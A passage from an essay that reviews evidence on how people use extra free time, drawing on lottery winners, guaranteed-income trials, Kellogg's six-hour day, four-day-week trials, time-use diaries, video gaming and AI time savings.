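Kaplan's later survey, from 1985, found that only 11% had quit, so the results vary widely between samples. Within each American study, though, people who won more were more likely to stop working. These results suggest that most people keep their jobs when a prize makes them comfortable, and that many, perhaps more than half, leave when it makes them rich for life.

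### Buying time with the prize

Many winners who kept their jobs used the money to work less. In Sweden, 24% took full-time unpaid leave, often for a few weeks at a time, and 16% shortened their hours. Those who had won more were more likely to do either. But 62% did not quit, take leave or cut their hours.

Tax records are better evidence than surveys because they include people who don't answer surveys. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses the tax records of Americans who won state lotteries between 1999 and 2016. It compares each year's winners with people who won in a later year. Both groups play the lottery and chance decides who wins first, so if their earnings diverge after the first group wins, the money is the likely cause.

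For each dollar a year that a lottery prize provided, winners' households earned about 50 cents less from work and spent about 60 cents more. The two add up to more than a dollar because people who earn less also pay less tax. Households in the top quarter by income earned 67 cents less per dollar, and those in the bottom quarter 31 cents less. Richer households used more of the money to work less, while poorer ones used more of it to buy things.

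Swedish lottery winners cut their earnings less than American winners did. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied Swedish lottery players (249,278 of them, according to the research network J-PAL). For at least ten years, winners earned about 1.15 kronor less per year for every 100 kronor they had won. American winners earned about $2.30 less per year for every $100. The two studies measure prizes and earnings somewhat differently, but Golosov and colleagues find that the effects are smaller in Europe even on comparable measures.

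American lottery winners who kept working were no more likely than others to change employers. Those who did change were more likely than before to go to a firm that paid less, presumably for a more pleasant job. This suggests that many people who can afford to care less about pay look for better work instead of giving up work.

### Lottery winners and their neighbours

Winning the lottery also changes whom people see. *Does Money Strengthen Our Social Ties?* (Costa Font and Powdthavee, 2021) uses a survey that interviewed the same British people year after year. People who won more became more likely to meet friends on most days and less likely to talk to neighbours on most days. They also reported having fewer people who would listen to them or help in a crisis.

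The researchers suggest that people choose friends for pleasure but often rely on neighbours for practical help, such as shared childcare, that money can also buy. This fits both Adam Smith's hope that people who no longer need each other would choose friends more freely and Lindsey's fear that they would drift away from the people next door. The ties that weakened were those between neighbours, which a village-like community depends on.

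The evidence is thin, however. The average win was £217, and the effect comes mostly from a few very large ones. Only 28 of the 16,592 reported wins were £10,000 or more, so a few unusual people could have produced the whole pattern.

Winners also tend to stay near home. Golosov and colleagues find that the chance of moving to another neighbourhood rose by about a quarter in the first year after a win and then fell most of the way back, so winners seem to move once and settle. The Irish Times' *Big wins do not bring a lottery happiness* reports that more than half of the 294 British winners surveyed had not moved house, and that those who had went nine miles on average. Among the mostly richer winners of the 2024 survey, 74% had moved, but Saga's *What it's like to win the National Lottery* says that people who move usually stay close to family and friends.

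In the 2024 survey, 95% of winners had given money to relatives, and 38% said their social life had improved. Nearly a third had put electronic gates on their homes. The lottery operator has an interest in showing that winners are happy, but independent research also finds that winning has benefits. In Stockholm University's *Winning the lottery*, the economist Erik Lindqvist describes a survey of almost 5,000 Swedish players. Winners were more satisfied with their lives many years later, but he found no clear effect on how happy they felt.

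Wealthy people also volunteer. Oxford Economics found that 31% of the British millionaires had done voluntary work. Like the women Ostrander studied, they joined existing organisations.

### A thousand dollars a month

A lottery prize arrives all at once, and lottery players may differ from other people. Trials of guaranteed income pay a regular sum to people chosen at random. In the recent American trial that paid the most over a long period, 1,000 people on low incomes in two states received $1,000 a month for three years. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared them with 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and the $1,000 payments raised household income by about 40%.

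The recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, or 12 minutes a day, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. The share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower. Few people seem to have shortened their hours within a job, probably because employers rarely let them. Instead, some left their main job or took longer to find a new one.

To find out what people did with the extra time, the researchers used a time diary on a phone app. Once or twice a month, they asked participants to record a day in 15-minute steps, including whom they were with. Most of the extra time went to leisure, and some went to travel and other activities. Time spent on childcare, exercise and looking for work did not change.

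The recipients did not spend noticeably more time with friends or relatives, or alone. Time with the boss fell, and this was the closest to a clear change among the kinds of company the app asked about. Leisure with others and leisure alone both rose a little, but neither by enough to rule out chance. The payments had no clear effect on marriage or divorce. Recipients felt better in the first year, but no better than the comparison group by the second.

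Twelve minutes a day is too little to rebuild a social life, so this trial is a weak test of what people would do with a free week. The recipients knew that the payments would stop after three years, and $12,000 a year is not enough to live on. Chan and colleagues left such trials out of their review because the participants still need to work. The recipients' neighbours did not get the money, so they were probably at work when a recipient took a weekday off.

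More recent evidence makes even the small fall in work less certain. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts at least 122 American trials between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that chose recipients at random and published results on jobs, the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. But 26 of these 30 trials paid fewer than 500 people, so chance plays a large part in their results. The 122 trials also paid less, about $12,000 per person ($481 million to more than 40,000 people), compared with $36,000 in Vivalt and colleagues' trial.

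### Citizens of the Gulf states

The oil-rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf shared out money by giving citizens government jobs. According to Chan and colleagues, in 2001 the state employed more than 60% of working citizens in most of these countries, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates. The jobs were secure, paid better than private-sector jobs and demanded less. Many young people preferred to stay unemployed until one came up.

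Public employees in Arab countries report greater happiness and life satisfaction than private employees, whose jobs are harder and less secure. This shows that people can live well with light duties, but not that the duties themselves make them happy. Citizens paid the same salary to stay at home might have been just as satisfied, or might have missed working.

Evidence from the United States suggests that state jobs can do lasting good. During the Great Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps hired young men for outdoor work such as planting trees and housed them in camps of about 200. The men who took part lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. The camps were the size of a village, but the men came for the wages and went home when their term ended.

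Gulf citizens' security made them dependent on the state. After the oil price fell in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but many were used to higher pay than these firms offered. When governments cut subsidies on necessities and people objected, the authorities often responded with repression. Chan and colleagues see the same weakness in marriages where one partner has no income. Wives who earn their own money are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave satisfying ones. People who depend on a husband or a government for money have less power to refuse what that husband or government demands.

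The citizens' comfort also depends on other people's work. Foreigners hold most of the jobs in the Gulf monarchies, including building houses, driving taxis and cleaning kitchens. A citizen with a quiet desk job and a foreign housekeeper lives a little like a noble at Versailles. In a post-work economy, machines would do the foreigners' work. That would remove the injustice, but it would still matter who controls the machines.

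Kuwait has a custom that looks much like the evening company of a village. A *diwaniya* is a reception room in a family's house and the gathering held there, often on the same evening each week. The guests, usually men, are relatives, friends and neighbours who drop in to drink tea, discuss politics and arrange favours. Short working days may make it easier to sit up late, but the custom is older than the oil wealth, so free time did not create it. Like the West Enders, Kuwaitis kept up circles they already had.

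### Why new small communities are rare

Of these four groups, only retirees have moved into new communities in large numbers. The best American figure is 3% of older households, most of them in places much bigger than a village. There is no sign that lottery winners, cash recipients or Gulf citizens have used their freedom to set up small communities of their own.

Timing may be part of the reason. Somebody who wins the lottery at 40 has free days that friends and relatives don't share. Chan and colleagues report that couples who retire together tend to do well, while those who retire at different times often have more friction and less satisfying marriages. If a whole generation stopped work at once, people would have more company during the day and would find it easier to found a village than a lone winner does.

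But retirees already have friends who are free at the same time, and most still want to stay in their current homes. They have a house they know, a doctor, and children or old friends nearby. People who stop work in middle age would have many of the same reasons to stay, as well as their children's schools. If less work does bring people closer together, it will probably do so mostly in the streets where they already live. However, the limited British lottery figures suggest that money makes neighbours matter less.

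## Workers given a shorter week: Kellogg's six-hour day and recent four-day-week trials

When an employer or a government shortens the working week for everyone, workers keep their jobs and most of their pay, unlike the unemployed of Marienthal, who had free days but hardly any money. Their colleagues also get more free time, whereas lottery winners have free days that their friends don't share. If a few more free hours were enough to make a neighbourhood livelier, we should see that where these workers live.

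### Six hours in Battle Creek

On 1 December 1930, a year into the Great Depression, the cereal maker W. K. Kellogg replaced the three eight-hour shifts at his plant in Battle Creek, Michigan, with four six-hour shifts to create jobs for the town's unemployed. The change covered the entire plant except the general office and a few other occupations. The main history of the experiment is Hunnicutt (1996), *Kellogg's Six-hour Day*.

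In 1932 the US Department of Labor's Women's Bureau interviewed 434 women who worked at the plant. *A Study of a Change from 8 to 6 Hours of Work* (Best, 1933) reports the results without naming the company. The number of women on the payroll rose from 298 to 415 within about two months, so the plan created jobs.

Kellogg raised women's hourly rates by 12.5% at once and by the same amount a year later. After the second raise, a woman working six hours a day instead of eight earned about 6% less in basic pay. Those on evening and night shifts also lost a supplement. Best found that 77% of 196 women earned less after the change, though nine in ten of these lost less than a fifth of their wages. Consumer prices fell by roughly 15% over the same months, so many of the women could buy at least as much as before. Few complained, since friends elsewhere had taken pay cuts without getting any time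 off.

About 85% of the women liked the six-hour day, as did 77% of those who had worked both schedules at the plant. Nearly all the women who preferred eight hours did so for the money. More than half of those who could compare the two schedules felt equally tired on both, perhaps because the short shift had no lunch break.

### What the women did with twelve extra hours

The plant ran six days a week, so each woman gained twelve hours. Most spent at least part of that time on housework.

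| Main use of the extra time | Women |
|---|---|
| Home duties | 224 |
| Home duties and recreation | 69 |
| Recreation | 49 |
| Rest | 41 |
| Study or a new interest | 16 |

Some women did the same housework at an easier pace. Others took on more, such as canning fruit, gardening, or washing they had previously sent out, so their total work fell by less than twelve hours. Of the married women, 55% preferred the short day mainly because it left more time for home duties, compared with 4% of single women. The single women more often played tennis, swam or went for drives. One woman was learning to fly, and another was going out with her husband in the evening for the first time in 12 years.

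The evidence on clubs and churches is much weaker. Hunnicutt interviewed hundreds of workers and other residents decades later, and concluded that amateur sports, clubs, churches, bars and voluntary work had all gained from the six-hour day. But he had no figures on the use of libraries or sports grounds like those Jahoda and colleagues collected at Marienthal. His interviewees were remembering their youth, and in the 1930s many people in Battle Creek had time for sports because they were unemployed.

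The interviews are more convincing about family life, which people could describe from their own experience. One mother remembered canning as the time when her sons talked most freely. This is some support for Brink Lindsey's view that people grow close by doing necessary things together, and it suggests the task need only be partly necessary, since she could have bought the fruit in tins.

The four shifts changed at midnight, six in the morning, noon and six in the evening, so neighbours who worked at the same plant could be free at different times. More than half of the women who disliked the six-hour day worked the evening or night shift. One of them said that "there's not much you can do with leisure time" in the middle of the night.

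### Why the workers went back to eight hours

During the Second World War the government ordered longer hours, and Kellogg's returned to three shifts. Management wanted to keep them after the war and offered workers more money to agree. The workers voted three to one for six hours in 1945, and again in 1946. These votes are the best evidence that most workers, men included, preferred the time to the money, because the Depression was over and sharing out jobs no longer seemed urgent.

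The company wanted longer shifts partly because pensions and insurance cost about as much for a worker on six hours as for one on eight, so four shifts were more expensive than three. Kellogg himself had handed over to a manager who did not share his ideals. The company let departments choose longer hours, and one after another they did so in the late 1950s and the 1960s. Senior men in skilled jobs led the change, saying that a man needed full-time pay and that short hours were for women or the lazy. After 1960 most of the remaining six-hour workers were women. In 1984 the company threatened to move most of the plant's jobs to other cities unless the last six-hour departments accepted eight hours, and in December a majority of these workers voted to do so.

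Hunnicutt thinks the main cause was a change in values, since the workers were richer in the 1960s than in the 1930s and could more easily have afforded to work less. This is plausible for the department votes, but the final vote is weak evidence of what people valued, because workers were choosing between longer hours and possibly no job.

### Four-day weeks in 141 firms

Most recent experiments shorten the week instead of the day. The largest of these combined trials in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that 2,896 people at 141 firms worked four days a week for six months on full pay. Wen Fan, a sociologist at Boston College, led the study, and her co-authors include Juliet Schor, who also estimated the hours of medieval labourers.

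Burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale from 0 to 10, according to The Jerusalem Post. Mental and physical health also improved. Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being* reports that 12 comparison firms that kept their usual hours did not show this pattern. The gains were still present a year after the start. *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) attributes them largely to better sleep and to people feeling more able to do their work. Seeing more of other people was not among the main explanations.

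Few of the workers had their week cut by a full eight hours. The average cut was five hours, according to Particle.news' *Global Four-Day Workweek Trial Yields Major Well-Being Gains and Firm Adoption*, and people whose hours fell by eight or more benefited most. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of shorter hours on full pay. The British firms in this table, which draws mainly on that review, probably also appear in the six-country study.

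| Trial | Who took part | Weekly hours | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six countries, published 2025 | 2,896 workers, 141 firms | About 5 fewer | 12 firms |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | About 2,900 workers, 61 firms | 38 to 34 | None |
| Portugal, 2023 | 332 workers, 41 firms | 41 to 36.5 | 122 workers, 14 firms |
| Iceland, 2015–2020 | 2,500 workers | 40 to 35 or 36 | 354 workers |
| Belgium, 2019 | About 60 staff of a women's organisation | 36 to 30 | Women already on shorter hours |
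| Sweden, 2005–2006 | 636 workers, 33 workplaces | 39 to about 29 | 266 of the 636, chosen almost entirely at random |

The biggest weakness of the six-country study is that the firms volunteered. A company that expects a four-day week to cause chaos doesn't sign up, so the results come from firms where the idea looked promising. The workers also rated their own health and mood, and knew that good ratings might help them keep the shorter week. Before the trial, each firm spent about eight weeks cutting pointless meetings and other wasted time, which could have made people happier even on a five-day week. Fan and her colleagues call for trials that assign firms at random.

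Earlier reports have worse problems. In *Nelipäiväinen työviikko?*, a column from the Finnish research institute Etla, the economist Antti Kauhanen objects that the widely quoted studies from Iceland and Britain lack a proper comparison group and come from organisations that campaign for a four-day week. Utzet and colleagues list a comparison group for Iceland, but the analysis did not adjust for other differences between the groups. The six-country study, which came out ten days after Kauhanen's column, included 12 comparison firms, but they only partly address his objection because they were not chosen at random.

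More than 90% of the firms in the six-country study kept the four-day week after the trial, but it can fail. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) describes a company where some employees squeezed longer hours into Monday to Thursday and others secretly worked on Fridays. Burnout rose, and the chief executive dropped the rule. In the newest trial, four Swiss firms cut the week to as little as 38 hours on full pay. *Studie zeigt weniger Fehltage von Angestellten bei Viertagewoche* (Pejakovic, 2026) reports that after six months staff missed fewer days of work, through sickness or for other reasons.

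### Time with family and friends

All 11 studies in the review that asked about work-life balance found an improvement. In Britain, 54% of participants said it had become easier to combine their job with housework, and in interviews people described the extra time with family and friends as a significant change. Men's time with their children rose by 27% and women's by 13%. But if men started at ten hours of childcare a week and women at 20, those increases would be nearly equal, at 2.7 and 2.6 hours. Most participants (68%) said the division of housework had not really changed.

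In the Belgian trial, women did more housework but found it less stressful, and they had more leisure and took more part in social life. This is the most encouraging result for the idea that shorter hours will revive communities, but it comes from about 60 people at one women's organisation, who may well be more inclined than most to join things.

The Swedish trial is better evidence, because the researchers assigned workplaces at random and asked people to keep a time diary for one week before the change and two separate weeks while hours were shorter. The working day was about two hours shorter, but total work fell by only 65 minutes on workdays, partly because people did more housework. Time for recovery, which included meals, rest and all kinds of leisure, rose by 53 minutes. The pattern was the same for men and women.

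Time spent on social activities, which the diaries recorded separately, did not clearly increase. The increase in leisure was in what the researchers called own time, such as watching television, using a computer, reading or pursuing a hobby. On days off, people spent somewhat more time on exercise, culture and trips, but this difference was no longer clear once the researchers adjusted for education and shift work.

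### When a whole country works less

Most of these trials gave time off to workers at a few firms while the rest of the city was at work. Economists have suggested that people gain more when everybody's hours fall together, because free time is worth more when friends have it too. National laws that shorten working hours come closer to testing this.

France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35, in large firms by 2000 and in small ones by 2002. *The Effect of Hours of Work on Social Interaction* (Saffer and Lamiraud, 2012) compared changes in the lives of workers affected by the law with changes in other people's lives over the same years. The law gave workers about 94 extra hours of leisure a year, or 15 minutes a day, but neither men nor women spent noticeably more time with other people. This may be partly because many employers gave the time as extra days of leave spread over the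 year, so workers did not all have the same afternoon free.

French workers were still somewhat happier with their free time. Lepinteur (2019), in *The shorter workweek and worker wellbeing*, finds that the French law and a similar one in Portugal raised satisfaction with work and leisure by 0.07 to 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average worker ahead of another 3% to 6% of workers. Rispal and Perona (2017), in *Réduction du temps de travail et bien-être des travailleurs*, summarise an earlier version of this research, in which only men gained in France, while in Portugal it was nearly the reverse.

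Japan reduced its standard week between 1988 and 1997, and South Korea did the same from 2004. Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh (2012), in *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time*, used time diaries from before and after these reforms. Across each population, the freed time went entirely to leisure and personal care, which includes sleep, and none went to housework. Women at Kellogg did spend freed time on housework, perhaps because a household in 1930 had more to wash and preserve by hand and because most of the Asian workers with long hours were men.

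The leisure in these diaries could be an evening with friends or watching television. A follow-up study, Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh's *A Gift of Time*, found only slight evidence that husbands and wives shared the freed time. If one partner's shorter week hardly changed the other's day at home, it probably did not lead to much more time with neighbours.

South Korea lowered the maximum week again in 2018, from 68 hours to 52. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of a New Limit on Working Hours* finds that workers covered by the cap spent substantially more on leisure. But the cap did not guarantee their pay. In a survey of shipbuilding workers, reported in Asia Business Daily's *55% of Small and Medium Shipbuilding Workers Say "Quality of Life Worsened"*, 73% had lost wages, and a common complaint was that a second job had taken up their leisure time. A government survey of workers in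 general found that 74% saw little change in pay. A third said their lives had improved and only 8% said they had got worse, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government: "77.8% of Workers Rate the 52-Hour Workweek Positively"*.

Cutting very long working hours can greatly improve health. Prodromidis, Karlsson and Kühnle (2025), in *Working Hours and Workers' Health*, find that when Sweden cut the week from 55 hours to 48 for certain occupations in 1920, deaths among these workers fell by around 15% over six years, partly because they had fewer accidents. France's later cut started from much shorter hours and had no comparable effect. Blue-collar workers at the state energy companies rated their health slightly lower afterwards.

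### Rest and family before neighbours

A moderate cut in hours, with job and pay kept, seems to give people more rest, make housework easier and leave more time for family. The evidence that it changes neighbourhood life consists of the memories of people in Battle Creek and a small group in Belgium. The French study found no increase in social life, and the Swedish diaries showed none either, although the Swedish workers gained about ten hours a week.

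Unlike the other places, Battle Creek had one big employer that shortened the day for a large part of the town and kept it short for more than a decade. Neighbours had time to start a team or a class and could find others who were free to come. A six-month trial can't show whether that would happen again, and most workers in it live scattered across a city where their friends work ordinary hours.

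Even in Battle Creek, the effect faded before the six-hour day ended. From the 1950s, by Hunnicutt's account, people increasingly stayed at home to watch professional sport on television instead of going out to see local women play baseball. Workers still on the short shift had as much free time as before, but fewer of their neighbours came out to spend it with them.

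## Where free time goes in rich countries: screens, boredom and time alone

Television kept people in Battle Creek at home even while some still worked six-hour shifts. Time diaries show the same change across the United States, where people have gained several hours of leisure a week since the 1960s and spend a growing share of it alone, mostly watching television or videos.

### More leisure since 1965

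In *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, Aguiar and Hurst (2007) compared time-use diaries from five American surveys between 1965 and 2003, leaving out retired people and anyone under 21 or over 65. Men gained about six to nine hours of leisure a week and women four to eight, depending on the definition of leisure.

Men gained time because their paid work, including commuting and breaks, fell by nearly 12 hours a week, while their housework and errands rose by about four. Women did about three hours more paid work but 11 hours less work at home. Total work, excluding childcare, therefore fell by almost eight hours a week for both men and women.

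The narrowest definition of leisure covers television, reading, socialising, sport, gardening and playing with children, while broader ones include sleep, meals and childcare. Using the narrowest, which is closest to leisure in the strict sense, Aguiar and Hurst find a gain of 6.4 hours for men and 3.8 for women. Juliet Schor had argued in *The Overworked American* that leisure was shrinking. Diaries are better evidence than people's estimates of their own working week, which tend to be too high, because all the activities in a diary have to fit into 24 hours.

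Less-educated people gained the most leisure. In 1965, men who had studied beyond high school had about as much leisure as men who had not. By 2003 the less-educated men had clearly more, because their paid work had fallen by 14 hours a week, compared with 8.5 for the others. Measured in hours, people with less money now have more free time, although Spence writes that class rations it. Some of them would presumably have preferred a job.

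Although free time grew, time spent at church, in social clubs and on volunteering fell by half an hour a week between 1965 and 2003. In 2025 people spent about two hours a week on religious, civic and voluntary activities combined, and 18 hours watching television.

### More leisure alone

Rinderknecht, Negraia and colleagues (2026), in *Unmarried and Increasingly Alone*, used diaries of Americans aged 19 to 65 to find out how much of their leisure people spent with others. They counted leisure as solitary if nobody else was physically present and the person was not on the phone or exchanging messages. The figures are minutes a day:

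| Leisure | 1965 | 1975 | 2003 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58 | 75 | 100 | 119 |
| With others | 185 | 209 | 173 | 156 |
| Total | 243 | 284 | 273 | 275 |

People spent about a quarter of their leisure alone in 1965 and more than two-fifths in 2018. Most of the growth in solitary leisure was in watching television and videos.

Living arrangements explain part of this change. Unmarried people living alone made up 7% of the sample in 1965 and 21% in 2018. After adjusting for age, education and similar differences, Rinderknecht and colleagues find that this group's shared leisure fell by 41 minutes a day and its solitary leisure rose by 118 minutes. Everybody else had about as much shared leisure as in 1965, but their solitary leisure rose by 40 minutes a day.

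Diaries miss some contact with other people. Someone who sends messages to friends while watching a film will usually report only the film. In a British study from 2015 that asked about secondary activities, people used their devices for almost three hours a day while doing something else, and used a computer as their main activity for about half an hour.

### What people without jobs do with the day

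The latest American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covered about 6,100 people in 2025. The last two rows of the table come from the bureau's *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by selected characteristics*. All figures are in minutes a day, averaged over the week.

| | Full-time workers | Part-time workers | Not employed |
|---|---|---|---|
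| All leisure | 239 | 293 | 400 |
| Television | 115 | 133 | 214 |
| Games and leisure computer use | 28 | 46 | 46 |
| Socialising | 32 | 35 | 39 |
| Waking time alone | 403 | 378 | 427 |
| Waking time with others | 473 | 449 | 385 |

People without a job had about 160 more minutes of leisure a day than full-time workers. They spent 99 more minutes watching television and seven more socialising. They also spent almost an hour and a half less each day with other people.

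The comparison is imperfect because many people without a job are retired, and older people watch the most television. Others are students, ill or looking after children. The socialising category is also narrow. It includes visits, parties and face-to-face conversation only when they are the main activity, so a family dinner counts as eating.

Other comparisons in the survey support the same conclusion, however. Average leisure ranges from 3.9 hours a day among people aged 35 to 44 to 7.4 hours among those over 75, but every age group socialises for between 31 and 40 minutes. Parents with a child under six have only 3.5 hours of leisure but socialise for 46 minutes, more than any age group. Having small children seems to increase the time adults spend together more than having free time does.

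People without a job socialised for 32 minutes on an average weekday and 55 minutes on a weekend day or holiday, although most were free all week. They probably socialised more at weekends because their friends and relatives were free then. Someone who stops working while others keep their jobs therefore gains many hours when few people are available. This is the best reason in the diaries to expect that people would socialise more if everyone worked less, but France's shorter working week did not lead to noticeably more time with others.

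Socialising has declined among Americans of all ages. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that the average fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day in twenty years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among people aged 15 to 24. Between 2015 and 2025, the time Americans spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day. The two changes are similar in size, but that does not prove that one caused the other.

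### When being alone does harm

Our World in Data (2025) calculates that Americans aged 15 to 29 spent about six hours a day alone in 2023, up from four in 2010. Much of the increase came during the pandemic and has not reversed. A video call with a friend counts as time alone in these figures.

Being alone during leisure seems worse than being alone during chores. In Dutch diaries, people who spent more of their leisure alone had poorer mental health, but women who did more of their housework alone did not. Older Americans reported feeling less happy during leisure alone than during leisure with others. Neither study can rule out that unhappy people withdraw from company.

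How time alone affects people depends a lot on whether they choose it. A psychologist writing in Middlebury Magazine associates "positive solitude" with wellbeing rather than loneliness. Our World in Data's *Who do Americans spend time with over their lives?* notes that Americans spend more time alone as they age, but that surveys don't necessarily find them lonely.

Rinderknecht and colleagues give two possible reasons why people who live alone spend so much more of their leisure by themselves than they used to. One is that they control their own time, and home entertainment has become more tempting. The other is that they depend more on cafés, bars, churches and libraries for company, and such places have declined. If home entertainment is the main reason, they will probably spend most of any extra free time alone, but if it is the loss of meeting places, reopening them could help. The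 diaries cannot settle this because they do not record whether people wanted company.

### Video games and young men's jobs

Better entertainment could also change how much people want to work. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, studied American men aged 21 to 30, whose working hours had fallen more since 2004 than those of older men or of women. Between 2004–7 and 2014–17, these men increased their time on video games and other recreational computing by 60%, or 2.7 hours a week. Their total leisure time rose by less than this, so they spent less time on all other leisure combined.

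Young men may have played more because they had less work, or they may have cut their working hours because games had improved. To separate the two, Aguiar and colleagues looked at changes in leisure that people had probably not chosen, such as those in states and industries hit hard by the 2008 recession. For each 1% of extra leisure, young men increased their gaming and computer time by about 2.5%. The researchers call an activity that grows faster than total leisure a *leisure luxury*, by analogy with goods that take up a growing share of people's spending as they get richer. On this estimate, extra leisure accounts for 22 percentage points of the 60% rise in young men's computer time. The researchers attribute the other 38 points to better games and computers.

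Improvements in a leisure luxury such as gaming strongly reduce the wish to work, because people tire of it more slowly than of most pastimes. When games improve, an extra free hour is therefore worth noticeably more to a young man who plays. Aguiar and colleagues calculate that better games and computers reduced young men's working hours by 2.2%, or less than an hour a week. That is nearly half of the fall in their hours since 2004, and almost three-quarters of the amount by which their fall exceeded older men's.

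The Week's *The great video game scare of 2017* objects that the gap between younger and older men opened during the recession, when employers were cutting jobs. Aguiar and colleagues agree that games explain little of the fall in those years. The economist Dean Baker points out that employment fell even more sharply among less-educated women, who are not known for playing video games. This suggests that employers needed fewer people without a degree, whether or not those people played games.

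The Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* uses an earlier version of the study's figures. Between 2004–7 and 2012–15, the time young men without a job spent on games rose by 2.5 hours a week, but their time on education and looking for work rose by 4.7 hours. Their total leisure fell by 4.8 hours. So these men were replacing other pastimes with games, and games had not made them lazy.

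The study's method also cannot separate the effect of better games from the effect of a change in attitudes, because it counts any general shift in taste towards gaming as an improvement in technology. If the expectation that young men should work had weakened, and they felt less ashamed to be at home playing, the results would look the same.

Most jobless young men could not have afforded to live alone. According to Chicago Booth's *Video Killed the Radio Star*, 46% of them lived with a parent or close relative in 2000, and 67% did in 2015. Erik Hurst, one of the researchers, worries about what will happen to these men in their thirties and forties. The result for other leisure matters more to the idea of a return to village life than the result for jobs. Young men had more free time and family close by, and the activity that grew was one they could do at home.

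### Boredom and the paradox of work

Keynes feared that people would not know what to do with their leisure. Because people soon forget a dull afternoon, researchers who study boredom use *experience sampling*, in which a pager or phone prompts people during the day to record what they are doing and how they feel.

Alycia Chin and colleagues (2017), in *Bored in the USA*, collected more than a million reports of what 3,867 American adults were doing and feeling, taken every half hour for seven to ten days. Boredom appeared in under 3% of the reports, but 63% of people reported it at least once. Men, young people, unmarried people and those on lower incomes were bored more often, and up to a third of these differences came from how the groups spent their time. Studying was among the most boring activities, so people get bored at work and school as well as in their free time.

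The best-known result from this method comes from *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (1989), in which Judith LeFevre and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi followed 78 workers for a week. They measured *flow*, a state of absorption that people reach when a task is demanding and they are good at it. They counted a moment as flow if both the challenge and the person's skill were above that person's average. By this measure, people were in flow in 54% of the moments at work and 18% of the moments at leisure. But they were more likely at work than at leisure to wish they were doing something else. Psychologists call this combination the paradox of work.

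The result partly follows from the definition, because most jobs are more demanding than most television programmes, so moments at work qualify more easily. In *Are You Happy While You Work?*, the economists Alex Bryson and George MacKerron (2017) instead used a phone app to ask tens of thousands of people in Britain how happy they were. Paid work ranked second lowest of 40 activities, above only being ill in bed.

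The two findings are compatible, since a task can be absorbing without being pleasant at the time. They suggest that people would miss the challenge of a job more than the job itself. A choir or a football team can provide challenge, but people have to organise one, and in the diaries most choose something easier. Both studies describe leisure after a day's work, when people are tired, so they are weak evidence about people who have the whole week off.

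### How much free time is too much

*Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being* (Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield, 2021) found that among 21,736 participants in the American Time Use Survey, wellbeing rose with free time up to about two hours a day, stayed level, and then declined after about five. In another survey, of 13,639 workers, wellbeing also rose with free time only up to a point.

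People with seven free hours a day may be unhappy for other reasons, such as illness or unemployment, so the researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined having a set amount of free time every day for at least six months. Those who imagined seven hours expected to feel worse than those who imagined three and a half, mainly because they would feel unproductive. The difference largely disappeared when they imagined spending the seven hours on something productive, such as exercise or a hobby.

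The experiments measured what people expect to feel, and people in a society that values work may expect to feel guilty about idleness. The Ju/'hoansi hunters who stopped for a few weeks and let others feed them seem to have felt no guilt. The five-hour limit may therefore depend partly on the norm that people should work. The finding about how people spend the time would probably hold up better if that norm changed, because it fits the evidence on retired people who volunteer.

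### What workers do with time saved by AI

AI has begun to free small amounts of time, but so far people have spent most of it at work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. About 52% had used generative AI for work. Those who had used it in the previous week reported that it saved them an average of 3.8% of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, though about half of them had saved little or no time.

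There was almost no correlation between how much time workers saved and how much their reported output increased (0.008, where 1 would be a perfect match). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job. Workers who saved time were more satisfied even when their output did not change.

The conclusion rests partly on the absence of an expected change in output, and all the figures are workers' own estimates. The survey also predates more than a year of rapid progress in AI. Still, it suggests why the first gains from AI might never become time spent in the neighbourhood. An employee who finishes a report an hour early usually cannot go home, and may prefer not to tell the boss.

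AI also provides a new form of company. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a chatbot designed as a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who chose to use a chatbot most ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. The trial doesn't establish that heavy use causes loneliness, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more. Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening and also replace contact with friends.

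### Borretti's case against "just hanging out"

In *We Won't "Just Hang Out"* (2026), the programmer Fernando Borretti argues that a life of leisure among friends is unlikely even if AI makes everyone rich. He writes that people would have to meet, want each other's company and be worth talking to. He thinks AI undermines all three conditions.

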